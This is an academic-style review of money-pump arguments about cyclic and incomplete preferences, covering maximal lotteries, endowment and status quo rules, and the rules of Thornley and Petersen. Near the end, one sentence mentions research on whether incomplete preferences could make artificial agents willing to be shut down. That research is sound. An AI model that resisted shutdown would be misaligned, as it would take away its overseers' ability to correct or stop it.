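The conflict disappears when the investor can also choose mixes of the portfolios. The investor chooses A from all mixes of A and B, B from all mixes of B and C, and C from all mixes of C and A. From all mixes of the three, it chooses the lottery that gives A, B and C probabilities of 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. This lottery includes all three portfolios, so it is not in any of the smaller sets. The investor therefore never chooses it from the larger set and then rejects it in a smaller one.

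Brandl and Brandt prove a general version for rules that choose from sets containing every mix of their members. Under some technical conditions, including a form of continuity, such a rule passes both tests if and only if it always selects the unbeaten options of some continuous and convex preference relation. In the budget example, removing the unpopular proposal D therefore leaves the chosen budget unchanged. The result undermines the claim that consistent choice requires transitive preferences, but only if consistency means passing these two tests. Brandl and Brandt note that contraction and stronger versions of expansion together imply transitivity, and the maximal-lottery rule does not generally satisfy those stronger versions.

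### The defence against the pump

Fishburn makes two objections to the money pump argument. First, it brings in strategy and deception, which go beyond the basic problem of choosing from a set. He agrees that being a money pump is irrational, but finds it hard to imagine a sensible person playing along once they understand the game. Second, he thinks the argument shows a lack of imagination about how preferences could guide choice, because the agent can also consider lotteries over the options.

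The first complaint is weak against the standard money pump, which works without deception. A sensible person might well refuse to trade, but a theory of choice has to specify which offer they should refuse and why.

In *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, Fishburn (1991) objects that the pump applies "transitive thinking" to an intransitive world. Brandl and Brandt, who quote the remark, take the transitive thinking to be about money. If an agent's preferences need not be transitive, perhaps an observer should not judge it by a running total of its losses. But the argument relies only on a final comparison between B and B less three fees. The investor prefers B by its own standards, and we can conclude this without a chain of preferences.

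Brandl and Brandt reply that the trader offers the agent smaller sets of options one after another, never all the mixes of A, B and C at once. In the triangle, these sets are the three sides, none of which contains the maximal lottery, because it lies in the interior. If the agent could choose from the whole triangle, it would pick the maximal lottery and, according to Brandl and Brandt, would not want to exchange it for anything offered later.

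A fee strengthens this reply for the investor. Suppose it holds the mix and the trader offers A in exchange for the mix and a small fee. Without the fee, A and the mix each have an 8/21 chance of paying more, and they tie with probability 5/21. With the fee, the investor loses by swapping when they tie. Keeping the mix then gives the better result with probability 13/21, against 8/21 for swapping, so the investor keeps it. It would refuse B and C for similar reasons.

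### What the trader can still do

The defence works only if the lottery is available. Gustafsson holds that a money-pump argument requires only one possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent knowingly pays for what it could have kept for free. A trader could offer only two options at a time, so the possibility that another trader would offer every lottery over the three options is not enough to answer the argument.

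The investor can make the mix itself with a randomising device, but it must draw before the first offer. If it waits and tosses a coin when offered A for B, it can get only mixes of those two, and it prefers A to all of them. The draw must have it keep B with probability 1/7, trade once to reach A with probability 3/7, and trade twice to reach C with probability 3/7. The average cost is 9ε/7, slightly more than the ε for an equal draw.

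Even after small fees, the plan pays more than B with probability 3/7 and less than B with probability 3/7, so the investor is indifferent between the plan and keeping B. But the rule does not let the investor keep B, because the investor prefers A minus one fee to B. The investor must therefore pay fees to reach a lottery that it likes no better than B, which it had at the start.

Brandl and Brandt are right that the investor has no reason to pay to leave the mix, but because the investor is indifferent, the trader can use a small bribe to move it. Suppose the investor holds the mix, and the trader offers A together with a gift of $1,000. The gift turns ties into wins for A, so the investor accepts by 13/21 to 8/21. The trader can then sell it C, then B, then A again, for $5,000 each. The investor has now received $1,000 and paid $15,000, and it holds A again, so the trader can repeat the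 three sales.

Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, find a similar weakness in a market where three people receive chances of three objects, a, b and c. The third person prefers b to a and a to c, but is indifferent between b and c. She is also indifferent between an even mix of b and c and every other lottery, so no lottery beats the mix. A market with equal budgets gives her this mix and each of the other two a 1/2 chance of a and a 1/4 chance each of b and c. If she took c for certain, the others could share a and b equally, which they would both prefer. By her own preferences she would lose nothing, although she would end up with an object she likes less than a. Becker and colleagues prove that no assignment for these three people is both efficient and free of envy.

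The lottery also stops protecting the agent once someone draws it. The agent then wants to trade, just as it would after an equal draw.

In some cases, no draw between the options is needed. A bank could issue a single security with the combined payoffs, from $5m with probability 1/7 down to $1m with probability 1/7, and the investor would receive cash without ever holding A, B or C. The delegates can avoid the draw by splitting their budget, spending 1/6 of the money according to A's plan, 1/6 according to B's and 2/3 according to C's. Brandl and Brandt note that this assumes the delegates value a blend of budgets as they would the corresponding lottery, which leaves out diminishing returns and any interaction between departments.

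The investor can't copy the delegates by dividing its money among the portfolios in the ratio 3 : 1 : 3. That holding pays the weighted average of A, B and C, which is $3m with probability 5/9, about $4.3m with probability 2/9 and about $1.7m with probability 2/9. C pays more than this holding except when A pays $4m and C pays $2m, so C beats it with probability 5/9. The proof that the lottery is unbeaten doesn't apply to the holding, because the holding is a new option.

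### Choosing in two stages

Many decisions come in stages even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. A researcher, for example, may choose an experiment, see the result, and then decide what to do. LaValle and Fishburn (1988), in *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, study this kind of problem for agents who can randomise among their options. They argue that intelligent people have good reasons for cyclic preferences in too many settings for a theory of rational choice to exclude such preferences.

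LaValle and Fishburn compare three procedures. The holistic procedure treats the whole problem as a single choice among everything the agent could end up with. In the two sequential procedures, which they call naive and sophisticated, the agent first chooses a subset of the options and then chooses something from that subset. Both procedures compare subsets by extending the agent's preferences over single lotteries. Decision theorists usually call an agent naive if it starts on the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will carry the plan out, and sophisticated if it predicts its later choice and takes that prediction into account.

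Suppose the investor must first choose between the pair {A, B} and C alone, and can randomise at either stage. The procedures give different results when the three terms have their usual meanings.

| Procedure | First stage | Second stage, if it has the pair | Chances of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | The pair with probability 4/7, C with 3/7 | A with probability 3/4, B with 1/4 | 3/7, 1/7, 3/7 |
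| Naive | The same | A for certain | 4/7, 0, 3/7 |
| Sophisticated | C for certain | Does not arise | 0, 0, 1 |

The holistic plan requires the investor to give B a 1/4 chance when it reaches the pair. By then it would rather have A for certain, so the naive investor takes A. The sophisticated investor foresees that choosing the pair means getting A, and it prefers C to A, so it chooses C. It also prefers C to any mix of C and A, so it has no reason to randomise at the first stage.

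The sophisticated investor ends up with C even though it prefers B to C. B was in the pair, but the investor would not have chosen it from there. The result also depends on how the portfolios are grouped. If the first choice is between {B, C} and A, the investor expects to take B from the pair, so it chooses A. If the first choice is between {C, A} and B, it expects to take C from the pair, so it chooses B. In each case it gets the portfolio that stands alone, so whoever groups the portfolios can determine which one it gets.

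LaValle and Fishburn prove that each of their procedures has a definite solution when the mixes are generated from a finite number of options, but that the solutions can differ radically when preferences are intransitive. The solutions coincide when preferences are fully transitive. For example, an agent with transitive preferences and a single best option will choose that option from any subset that contains it, and will choose that subset at the first stage, however the options are grouped and whether or not the agent looks ahead.

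LaValle and Fishburn accept that this agreement between the three procedures can count as an argument for transitivity. Their concession carries some weight because both defend cyclic preferences. They also can't attribute the procedures' disagreement to giving up expected utility, because in their model the procedures agree for all transitive preferences, including some that violate expected utility theory.

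The disagreement also affects how an agent can calculate its best choice. For a special case of SSB utility, *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) lists every complete plan in a table and then finds optimal choices by linear programming. If the preferences are transitive, the agent can use backward induction instead. An agent with cyclic preferences can still calculate the best lottery over complete plans, but at a later step it may no longer want to do what the plan requires.

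## Keeping the endowed bundle

An investor that follows the maximal-lottery rule may pay to swap B for a mix it likes no better, when it could have kept B for free. An agent could instead adopt a policy of keeping its endowed bundle in such cases, so that its choices depend on that bundle as well as on its preferences.

### Two versions of the rule

Under the simplest version of this rule, the agent refuses every trade. No trader can collect a fee from it, whatever its preferences, but an agent that starts with a bad bundle keeps it for ever.

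The selective version lets the agent trade when no loop is involved. An agent that holds e gives it up for x only if it prefers x to e and no chain of preferences leads from e back to x. In such a chain, the agent prefers e to some option, that option to another, and so on down to x.

These trades can't form a loop. Suppose permitted trades took the agent from e to x₁, then to x₂, and eventually to f, and suppose the agent prefers e to f. It preferred each new option to the one before, so f ≻ … ≻ x₂ ≻ x₁. Since e ≻ f, there is a chain of preferences from e to x₁, and the rule forbids the first trade. If the series ends at e, the preferences behind the later trades already form such a chain.

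The proof covers the money pump as well as exact loops, because the pump ends at B less 3ε, which the investor likes less than B. The proof doesn't assume transitivity, but it does assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed and the agent knows them.

An investor that holds B prefers A, but it also prefers B to C and C to A, so it refuses to swap B for A. An investor that holds A refuses C because it prefers A to B and B to C. One that holds C refuses B because it prefers C to A and A to B. Under either version of the rule, the investor makes no trades and pays no fees.

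The two versions differ once there is a portfolio D that pays $500,000 for certain. The lowest payoff from A, B or C is $1m, so the investor prefers each of them to D. For now, the chains run only through the four portfolios and ignore fees. The investor doesn't prefer D to any other portfolio, so no chain starts from D, and the selective rule lets the investor pay ε to swap D for another portfolio. The table shows the results of six offers that go round the loop. The offers begin with A if the investor holds B, and with B if it holds D.

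| Starts with | Accepts every preferred swap | Blunt rule | Selective rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B less 6ε | B | B |
| D | C less 6ε | D | B less ε |

The blunt investor saves one fee by keeping D and gives up at least $500,000.

### Free improvements and gifts

The selective rule can require the investor to refuse a free refund when the chains can include portfolios with fees deducted. Suppose the investor holds A less ε, and someone offers it A for nothing. It prefers A less ε to B, B to C, and C to A. A chain therefore leads from A less ε to A, so the rule requires the investor to refuse A.

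The investor can't leave D either. It prefers D to C less $1.6m, which pays only $400,000 two times in three. It prefers C less $1.6m to A less $700,000, and A less $700,000 to B. It would therefore keep a guaranteed $500,000 when it could have a guaranteed $3m.

The agent can avoid both results by accepting any option that is certain to pay more than what it currently holds and applying the selective rule to all other offers. It then takes the refund and leaves D.

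Permitted trades still cannot form a loop under this exception. Suppose they did. If any trade in the loop was not a plain improvement, the preferences behind the other trades would form a chain back to the bundle given up, and the rule would have forbidden that trade. If all the trades were plain improvements, the agent's payoff would have risen at every step, so the agent could not have returned to its starting point. The agent also cannot start with B and end up with B less 3ε, because a free swap back to B would be a plain improvement and would complete a loop.

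The repair is only partial. Suppose portfolio E pays $6m with probability 1/10 and $500,000 otherwise. Each of A, B and C pays more than E with probability 9/10, but none is certain to. The investor also prefers E to C minus $1.6m, so the same chain leads from E to B, and the investor has to keep E.

Limiting the chains to full-value portfolios, as in the table, would let the investor trade away from E. An agent could hold each portfolio at most once, so with n portfolios to trade it would pay at most n − 1 fees. But this limit weakens the guarantee for agents whose preferences are intransitive without forming a loop. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but is indifferent between X and Z. Starting with Z, it could pay ε to swap Z for Y and another ε to swap Y for X, ending with X less 2ε, which it likes less than Z. If the chains can include portfolios reduced by fees, the agent foresees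 this and keeps Z.

With either kind of chain, the repaired rule also makes the investor turn down generous offers. An investor that holds B refuses A even with a gift of $1.5m, although it prefers A to B without any gift. It accepts only if the gift exceeds $2m and so raises A's lower payoff above $3m. In the previous section, a gift of $1,000 was enough to draw the holder of a maximal lottery into the pump. The repaired rule prevents that, but in doing so it makes the investor refuse harmless gifts as well.

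### Finding the loop by trading

An agent may not know its preferences in advance. Suppose the investor starts with B and compares portfolios only when someone offers a trade. It finds that it prefers A to B and pays ε to switch. It then finds that it prefers C to A and pays again. It has not yet compared B with C, so it knows of no chain from A to C. When the trader offers B, the investor discovers that it prefers B to C, recognises that its three preferences form a loop, and refuses.

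By then the agent has paid two fees and holds C, which it likes less than the B it started with. In a loop of n options, the same agent can pay n − 1 fees before it has all the comparisons it needs. A trader who finds new goods that form new loops can repeat the process.

MacIver (2016), in *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, proposes a similar rule for an agent with a memory, which is to stop trading in a good once it notices that someone is pumping it. The agent could avoid even the early losses by comparing every pair of options before its first trade. Finding a chain is then easy, but 100 options require 4,950 comparisons, while the blunt rule requires none. MacIver similarly thinks transitivity takes too much knowledge and computation to achieve. He also argues that most people who ask about our preferences are neutral or cooperative. If he is right, losing two fees now and then may be better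 than making thousands of comparisons.

### Who chooses the endowment

Three investors with the same cyclic preferences will keep different portfolios if one starts with A, one with B and one with C. Their preferences don't explain the difference. Whoever hands out the starting portfolios decides what each investor ends up with, just as the department head could decide Mr. S.'s career by giving him a first post. If an investor starts with D, the trader decides, because the investor keeps whichever of the other three the trader offers first.

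The rule can also block trades that both sides would welcome. Suppose one investor holds B and prefers A, while another, whose preference loop runs the other way, holds A and prefers B. A free swap would give each the portfolio they prefer, but both refuse because each also has a chain of preferences that ranks their own portfolio above the other's.

Keeping the endowed bundle looks like status quo bias, which *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) defines as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. Nebel discusses the Reversal Test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to detect irrational cases of this bias. Someone who opposes a change in one direction considers the opposite change. If they oppose both, they should explain why neither could improve matters. If they can't, they have reason to suspect an irrational bias.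 Bostrom and Ord apply the test to people who oppose raising human intelligence but would also oppose lowering it.

An investor that prefers A to B can still defend keeping B by pointing out that swapping would start a series of trades that cost money and lead back to B. Nebel lists the cost of a transition, along with uncertainty and the effort of deliberating, among the considerations that often justify keeping the status quo. This defence is good as long as the trader has more offers to make, but it fails if A is offered once and no further trade is possible. Both versions of the rule still require the investor to refuse A in that case.

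Nebel's defence of status quo bias is broader. On subjective theories, no preference is irrational just because of what it is for, although it may have to survive full information and clear thinking. Nebel argues that status quo bias often would. If a subjectivist required ideal agents not to know which option is the status quo, that would settle the question by stipulation. The argument answers one charge of irrationality against the investor, but it gives the investor no positive reason to keep B. Nebel does offer one, but it relies on a different theory, on which a bias towards existing things of value can be rational. This is plausible for an old building, but much less so for a claim to $3m.

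### Preferring an option and preferring to swap for it

An investor that prefers A to B but won't exchange B for A seems to contradict itself. One reply is that these are two different attitudes. MacIver distinguishes which of two options someone would rather acquire when they have neither from whether they would give up one they have for the other. He thinks it is reasonable to hold a change to a higher standard than a fresh choice, because people know how to live with what they have.

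The two attitudes diverge in Nebel's opening example. New Coke did much better than the original in blind taste tests, but when Coca-Cola replaced the original in 1985, American customers objected to losing it, even though they did not dislike the taste of the new drink.

The distinction removes the contradiction, but reluctance to swap does not necessarily stop a money pump. Suppose the investor swaps only for a portfolio that pays more with probability above 60%. It still gives up C for B and B for A, since the new portfolio pays more with probability 2/3 in each case. It refuses to give up A for C, where the probability is only 5/9, so its swaps no longer form a loop. But an investor that starts with C pays two fees to reach A, although it prefers C to A. Under the selective rule, it would have kept C.

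A threshold of 70% would stop all three swaps and still let the investor leave D and E, but it would not stop the swaps in some longer loops. Suppose the payoffs of ten options follow one of ten equally likely rankings, each formed by moving the top option of the previous ranking to the bottom. Each option then pays more than the next with probability 9/10, and the tenth pays more than the first with the same probability. Any fixed threshold below 100% would allow every swap in a long enough loop of this kind.

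In *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, Munro and Sugden (2001) show that the problem also arises in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's theory, in which people give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose a person can hold any of three bundles of two goods: (1, 3), (2, 2) or (3, 1). Gaining one unit of the first good adds 12 to the value of a swap, and losing one unit of the second subtracts 10. Moving from (1, 3) to (2, 2), or from (2, 2) to (3, 1), therefore gives a net gain of 2. Moving from (3, 1) back to (1, 3) means losing two units of the first good, which subtracts 14, and gaining two units of the second, which adds 17, for a net gain of 3. The person therefore makes all three swaps.

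Losses weigh more than gains here, since losing one unit of the first good carries a penalty of 13. But losing a second unit adds only 1 to the penalty, so one large loss does not outweigh several small gains.

Munro and Sugden exclude such loops by assumption. Under their condition of weak acyclicity, if a series of willing swaps leads from x to y, the person who then holds y does not strictly prefer x. They defend the condition partly on psychological grounds, since reluctance to leave the status quo makes people less willing to take each step of a cycle. They also assume that a person's preferences are complete and transitive given any one endowment. This rules out a loop like the investor's, which does not depend on what the investor holds.

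Their theory does capture how an endowment can determine a choice. They call a bundle a reflexive optimum if someone who already holds it would rank it best among those available, and there can be more than one such bundle. A selective investor likewise keeps whichever of A, B and C it already holds.

The selective investor's preferences still lead to some trades, and an attitude that never did would be a strange sort of preference. When the investor holds D and can choose between A and B, it takes A. If it can choose among A, B and C, the rule allows it to trade D for any of them but doesn't determine which. An investor that starts with nothing has no endowment to guide its choice. It could draw lots and treat the result as its new endowment, which would give it a reason not to trade after the draw. The retention rule therefore deals with the pump but leaves the initial choice to some other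 rule.

### Formal models

Bossert and Sprumont (2001), in *Non-Deteriorating Choice*, study agents whose choices never make them worse off than their endowment. The agent need not choose the best option available. There need only be some ordering of the options that ranks whatever the agent chooses at least as high as what it held. The ordering must be complete and transitive, and it must have no ties, because an ordering that ranked everything equal would fit any behaviour.

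Bossert and Sprumont prove that such an ordering exists if and only if the choices satisfy a condition they call ND-Congruence. If an agent has moved from y to x, directly or through a series of choices, it must never choose y when it holds x. In one of their examples, an agent takes the preferred option from each pair in a loop of three, whichever of the two it holds, and no transitive ordering fits its choices. The blunt agent meets the condition because it never moves, and the selective agent does because its trades can't form a loop.

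A transitive ordering can therefore fit the trades of an agent whose preferences form a loop. For the selective investor with the four portfolios, any ordering that puts D last fits the trades. The ordering describes which way the investor trades and need not match the investor's own comparisons.

ND-Congruence does not exclude a pump with fees. Because of the fees, the investor never returns to exactly the same option, so an ordering could rank B less 3ε highest. Bossert and Sprumont deal with this problem for bundles of goods by requiring the ordering to rank a bundle higher if it has more of some good and no less of any other. In one of their examples, a person gives up (1, 2) for (2, 0) and then (2, 0) for (0, 1). The person gains some of one good in each trade but ends up with less of both, so no such ordering fits. If money is one of the goods, the requirement also excludes the pump,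 because the ordering would have to rank B less 3ε both above and below B.

Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, assume more. Their agent has a utility function U and, for each endowment x, a set Q(x) of options that appeal to the agent when it holds x. With no endowment, the agent chooses the available option with the highest U. If it holds x, it chooses the available option in Q(x) with the highest U. When Q(x) contains only x, the agent follows the blunt rule.

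In this model, the agent never moves to an option with lower utility U, and Masatlioglu and Ok show that its trades can't form a cycle. If U also rises with money, the agent can't be money-pumped, because a pump would move it from B to B less 3ε, which has lower utility.

Attachment to the endowment does not prevent the cycle. Under the weaker of the two axioms on status quo bias, an agent that would swap x for y must also be willing to choose y over x when it holds neither, and an agent willing to choose y in that case must be willing to keep y when it holds y. An investor that pays for every preferred swap satisfies this axiom and still loses money. It violates a different axiom, which requires choices from different sets to be consistent when the endowment is the same. With no endowment, the investor fails this requirement just as it failed the contraction test.

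The selective investor violates the same axiom. When it holds D and can choose between two of the other portfolios, its choices follow the loop. Masatlioglu and Ok reconcile attachment to an endowment with transitive preferences, but they do not defend cyclic ones.

Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, show that an agent's behaviour can be invulnerable to money pumps even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions. Such behaviour can also meet a further requirement they call maximal opportunism.

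Masatlioglu and Ok's basic model places no restrictions on how Q varies between endowments. An agent may therefore refuse to exchange z for y but agree to exchange z for x and then x for y. It would then pay two fees for something it had refused to buy for one. Masatlioglu and Ok exclude this with a stronger axiom. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) had already used the main part of this axiom, which requires that if an agent would choose y while holding x, it would choose only y from the same set while holding y. In the resulting model, Q is transitive, so if x appeals to the agent when it holds z, and y appeals when it holds x, then y also appeals when it holds z.

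When the number of options is finite, this agent behaves as if it scored each option on several criteria. It gives up its endowment only for an option that scores at least as well on every criterion, and if several do, it picks one with the highest total. If Mr. S. judged jobs by rank and salary this way, he would keep whichever job he had, because each of the others is worse in either rank or salary. If he had no job, he would choose the one with the highest total, so his choices would no longer form a loop. Masatlioglu and Ok note that the model is closely related to Truman Bewley's, in which the agent keeps its endowment because its preferences are incomplete.

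## Keeping the status quo when preferences are incomplete

The selective rule protects the investor by making it refuse A, even though it prefers A to the B it holds. An agent with incomplete preferences can get similar protection while giving up less, because the swaps that endanger it don't offer anything it prefers to what it holds.

### Intransitive choices without a preference loop

Suppose a second investor ranks portfolios by average payoff but knows only that the chance of A paying $4m is between 60% and 75%. The investor prefers one portfolio to another only if its average is higher for every chance in that range. A averages between $2.8m and $3.25m, while B pays $3m for certain, so the investor prefers neither.

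Let A+ be portfolio A plus $10,000 in cash. The investor prefers A+ to A, because the cash is worth having whatever the chance is. But A+ averages between $2.81m and $3.26m, so the investor prefers neither A+ to B nor B to A+.

Gustafsson calls this kind of relation a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, a gap can persist when one option improves slightly. If the investor were indifferent between A and B, another $10,000 would make it prefer A+ to B. With a gap, it may still prefer neither. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and who may still be unable to rank them when a dollar is added to the egg.

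An investor that holds A+ has no preference against swapping it for B, or against then swapping B for A. If it makes both swaps, it ends up $10,000 worse off. It has chosen B over A+ and A over B, although it would choose A+ over A. These choices are intransitive, but the preferences contain no loop, because the only strict preference among the three options is for A+ over A.

A single choice cannot distinguish a gap in an agent's preferences from indifference, since the agent might take either option in both cases. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, distinguishes them using sequences of trades. Swaps between options the agent is indifferent about never leave it with something worse than it started with, while swaps across a gap can.

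### Tossing a coin or selecting one option

Suppose the investor starts with A+ and tosses a fair coin whenever it faces a gap. It keeps A+ with probability 1/2. Otherwise it takes B, and a second toss decides whether it swaps B for A, so it ends with A or B with probability 1/4 each. An investor that keeps the status quo unless it prefers the alternative ends with A+.

A trader can also charge for the swaps. If each swap between A and B costs a small fee ε, the agent still can't rank the two portfolios. An agent that decides by tossing a coin therefore pays ε/2 per offer on average, as it would with a loop of strict preferences.

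In *Randomization vs. Selection*, Danan (2010) shows that systematically randomising between noncomparable options can expose an agent to a money pump, and that the agent can avoid the losses by deliberately selecting one of the options. Randomising between options the agent is indifferent about causes no such losses.

But the selections must be consistent with each other, because an agent that deliberately selected B over A+ and then A over B would lose $10,000 with certainty. The second investor could make its selections consistent by choosing as if the chance were one particular figure, without believing that figure is right. At 70%, A+ averages $3.11m, so the investor keeps it. At 62%, A+ averages $2.87m, so the investor swaps it for B and then refuses A.

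*Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) treats both approaches as ways of acting on incomplete preferences. It divides the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference and a theory of "implementation". A conservative policy favours the status quo, while a coherently arbitrary policy makes choices that the agent's preferences leave open but keeps them consistent with each other.

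### Bewley's inertia and Mandler's defence

Truman Bewley circulated a version of the conservative policy in 1986, in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part I*. The title refers to Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known chances from uncertainty about the chances themselves. Bewley's agent considers a range of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under all of them. The second investor is a simple case of such an agent. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent leaves the status quo only for an option it prefers.

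Bewley defends this behaviour by separating two meanings of "rational". One requires behaviour to serve the agent's preferences where it has them. The other requires all behaviour to come from preferences, and Bewley thinks it is unlikely that all behaviour does, except by definition. His agent can meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, uses incomplete preferences to explain why people tend to keep what they have. Behavioural economists usually let a person's preferences change with the endowment, as Munro and Sugden do. Mandler objects that this treats one person with different endowments as several agents, which makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves the person better or worse off. If preferences are fixed but incomplete, we can make that judgement, and keeping the status quo is consistent with self-interest,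 so people have no reason to stop doing it.

If strict preferences are transitive, it is easy to show that keeping the status quo is safe. The agent swaps only for something it prefers, so it ends with either its original bundle or something it prefers to that bundle. It also can't end with something worse than an offer it refused. Suppose it refused y while holding s, and ended with x. Then x is either s or something it prefers to s. If it preferred y to x, it would also have preferred y to s, and would have accepted y.

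An investor's choices can still look intransitive. An investor endowed with A keeps it when offered B, and one endowed with B keeps it when offered A+. If each refusal meant that the investor ranks its own portfolio at least as high as the one offered, then by transitivity it would rank A at least as high as A+. But an investor that holds A swaps it for A+ when offered the trade.

Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that such an agent can be rational. If a preference is just what an agent chooses, completeness is easy to satisfy, because the agent always has to do something. But then choices that do the agent no harm need not be transitive. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, transitivity is plausible, but the agent may have no judgement about some pairs. Defenders of the standard theory need both properties to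 hold for the same kind of preference.

*Marginal Utility Matters*, the introduction to Mandler's *Economics without Preferences*, suggests a further motive. A person with conflicting attitudes may decide to leave the status quo only when all of those attitudes favour the change. The second investor likewise leaves it only when every probability it considers possible favours the change.

### What the status quo rule can miss

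The safety argument covers what the agent holds and what a trader offers it directly. Mu's *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences* studies a decision-maker that goes through a list this way, comparing each new candidate with its current choice and keeping the current one if it can't compare them. If the list contains A, B and A+, the decision-maker never ends with A. Starting from A, it may pass over B, but it switches to A+ when it reaches it. The order still matters, because the decision-maker keeps B if B comes first.

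Some options can be reached only through others. Suppose the investor holds A, and the trader will exchange A for B and B for A+, but won't exchange A for A+. The status quo rule makes the investor refuse B, so it keeps A when it could have had A+ for free. An investor that tossed a coin at each exchange would get A+ with probability 1/4. Even if the status quo investor held B, it would keep B, because it doesn't prefer A+ to B.

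This kind of case came up in the debate over *Why Not Subagents*, an essay on agents with incomplete preferences. In reply, Thornley points out that an agent can avoid the loss only if it recognises that it can make the two swaps in sequence. The agent then needs a rule that applies to sequences and doesn't require it to keep what it already holds.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes such a rule, under which an agent that has turned down some option X will not later choose any option it strictly disprefers to X. An investor that has swapped A+ for B may keep B, but it may not then swap B for A, because it strictly prefers A+ to A. The rule leaves the investor free to choose either A+ or B at the start.

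By the earlier argument, an agent that follows the status quo rule also obeys the new rule when the trader makes every offer directly. The new rule also lets the agent switch between options it can't rank, as long as it doesn't later end up with something worse than it had before.

The rule also never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, provided that strict preferences are transitive, the agent knows what offers are coming, and it can use backward induction. Thornley proves this by contradiction. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It prefers X to Y, so the rule directs it to Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z. Both remaining options would be worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would not have turned X down.

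The guarantee fails if the agent lacks foresight. An agent might turn down A+ for an unopened contract and find that the contract offers only A or A less $5,000, both of which the rule forbids. Thornley replies that such a loss need not mean the agent's preferences are flawed, since its lack of knowledge may be to blame.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this idea into a formal rule for choosing complete plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent sets aside the plans its preferences rule out, then picks a remaining plan that no other remaining plan strictly dominated at an earlier stage. In the table, the investor knows the offers in advance, and the trader offers the last portfolio only in exchange for B.

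| Rule | Starts with A+, offered B, then A | Starts with A, offered B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at each gap | A+ 1/2, B 1/4, A 1/4 | A 1/2, B 1/4, A+ 1/4 |
| Keep the status quo | A+ | A |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A+ or B | B or A+ |

On the second route, Petersen's investor can't plan to keep A, because A+ is available and better. The investor has to take B and may then stop or continue.

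Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with an option worse than another it could have reached. The result holds whether the agent picks the plan that looks best at each step or uses a form of backward induction that considers each possible way of resolving a tie. In problems with chance events, the proof for the first approach also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

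### The money pump for completeness

Gustafsson argues that gaps in an agent's preferences are irrational, so the agent should not need a special rule for them. The argument begins with the route from A+ to B to A, which the agent knows in advance. Gustafsson concedes that this route makes a poor money pump, because nothing forces the agent to go on to trade B for A. The trader might only have swapped B for the agent's A+.

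Suppose an agent swaps A+ for B and then B for A. This pair of choices is irrational, because the agent ends with A when it could have kept A+. Gustafsson assumes that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, a series of choices can't be irrational unless at least one choice in it is. He finds nothing wrong with choosing A over B, because the agent prefers neither and A+ is no longer available. The mistake must therefore be the swap of A+ for B. He adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so the swap is irrational even if the agent would have kept B.

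So, as a precaution, the agent should not give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of that option and something it doesn't prefer to the worse version. On this route, that advice agrees with keeping the status quo. Gustafsson then builds a second pump that exploits this caution. The agent starts with A, and each refusal leads to the next offer.

| Offer | If the agent accepts, it ends with | If it refuses |
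|---|---|---|
| 1 | A less ε | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A less 2ε | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B less ε | It keeps A |

The agent reasons back from the last offer:

- At offer 4, it has a gap between A and B less ε, so it might choose either.
- At offer 3, refusing could leave it with B less ε, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. It would therefore accept B.
- At offer 2, it is in effect choosing between A less 2ε and B. This is another gap, so it might accept A less 2ε.
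- At offer 1, refusing could leave it with A less 2ε and could not lead to anything it prefers to A less ε. It therefore pays ε.

The agent ends with A less ε, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers. Unlike the two-step route, this pump requires the agent to pay at the first step. It works against the second investor with a fee of $10,000, because the gap between A and B remains when the fee is deducted from either one. Gustafsson needs this to hold for gaps in general, and assumes that if a gap remains after a small loss to one option, it also remains after a small loss to the other.

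An investor that keeps the status quo refuses every offer and ends with A. The rule against choosing options worse than those it has turned down also defeats the pump. At offer 4, the agent has turned down B, so it can't take B less ε and must keep A. At offer 2, it has turned down A less ε, so it can't take A less 2ε. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B, and the agent has no reason to pay. Thornley claims that the rule makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness.

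Thornley and Petersen ask whether incomplete preferences could help people design artificial agents that are willing to be shut down.

### Whether the agent should care what it turned down

Gustafsson objects that rules of this kind rely on sunk costs. Once the agent has B and can swap it for A, the A+ it gave up is gone. Remembering A+ doesn't make A any worse or B any better. If the agent regrets ending with A, it should regret giving up A+, since at the second step it only turned down B, which it didn't prefer to A. This reasoning underlies Decision-Tree Separability, which any backward-looking rule violates.

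The status quo rule has the same problem in a milder form. It needs no memory, because the agent only has to know what it holds now. But suppose two investors can't rank A and B. One holds A and can swap it for B, and the other holds B and can swap it for A. They have the same two options, but under the rule the first keeps A and the second keeps B.

The second investor has no preference between A and B, so remembering A+ does not have to outweigh one. The objection would be powerful if it did. The investor must settle the choice in some other way, and Gustafsson himself allows it to choose B. If it may choose B by tossing a coin, it is hard to see why it should not be allowed to choose B on the grounds that it once turned down A+.

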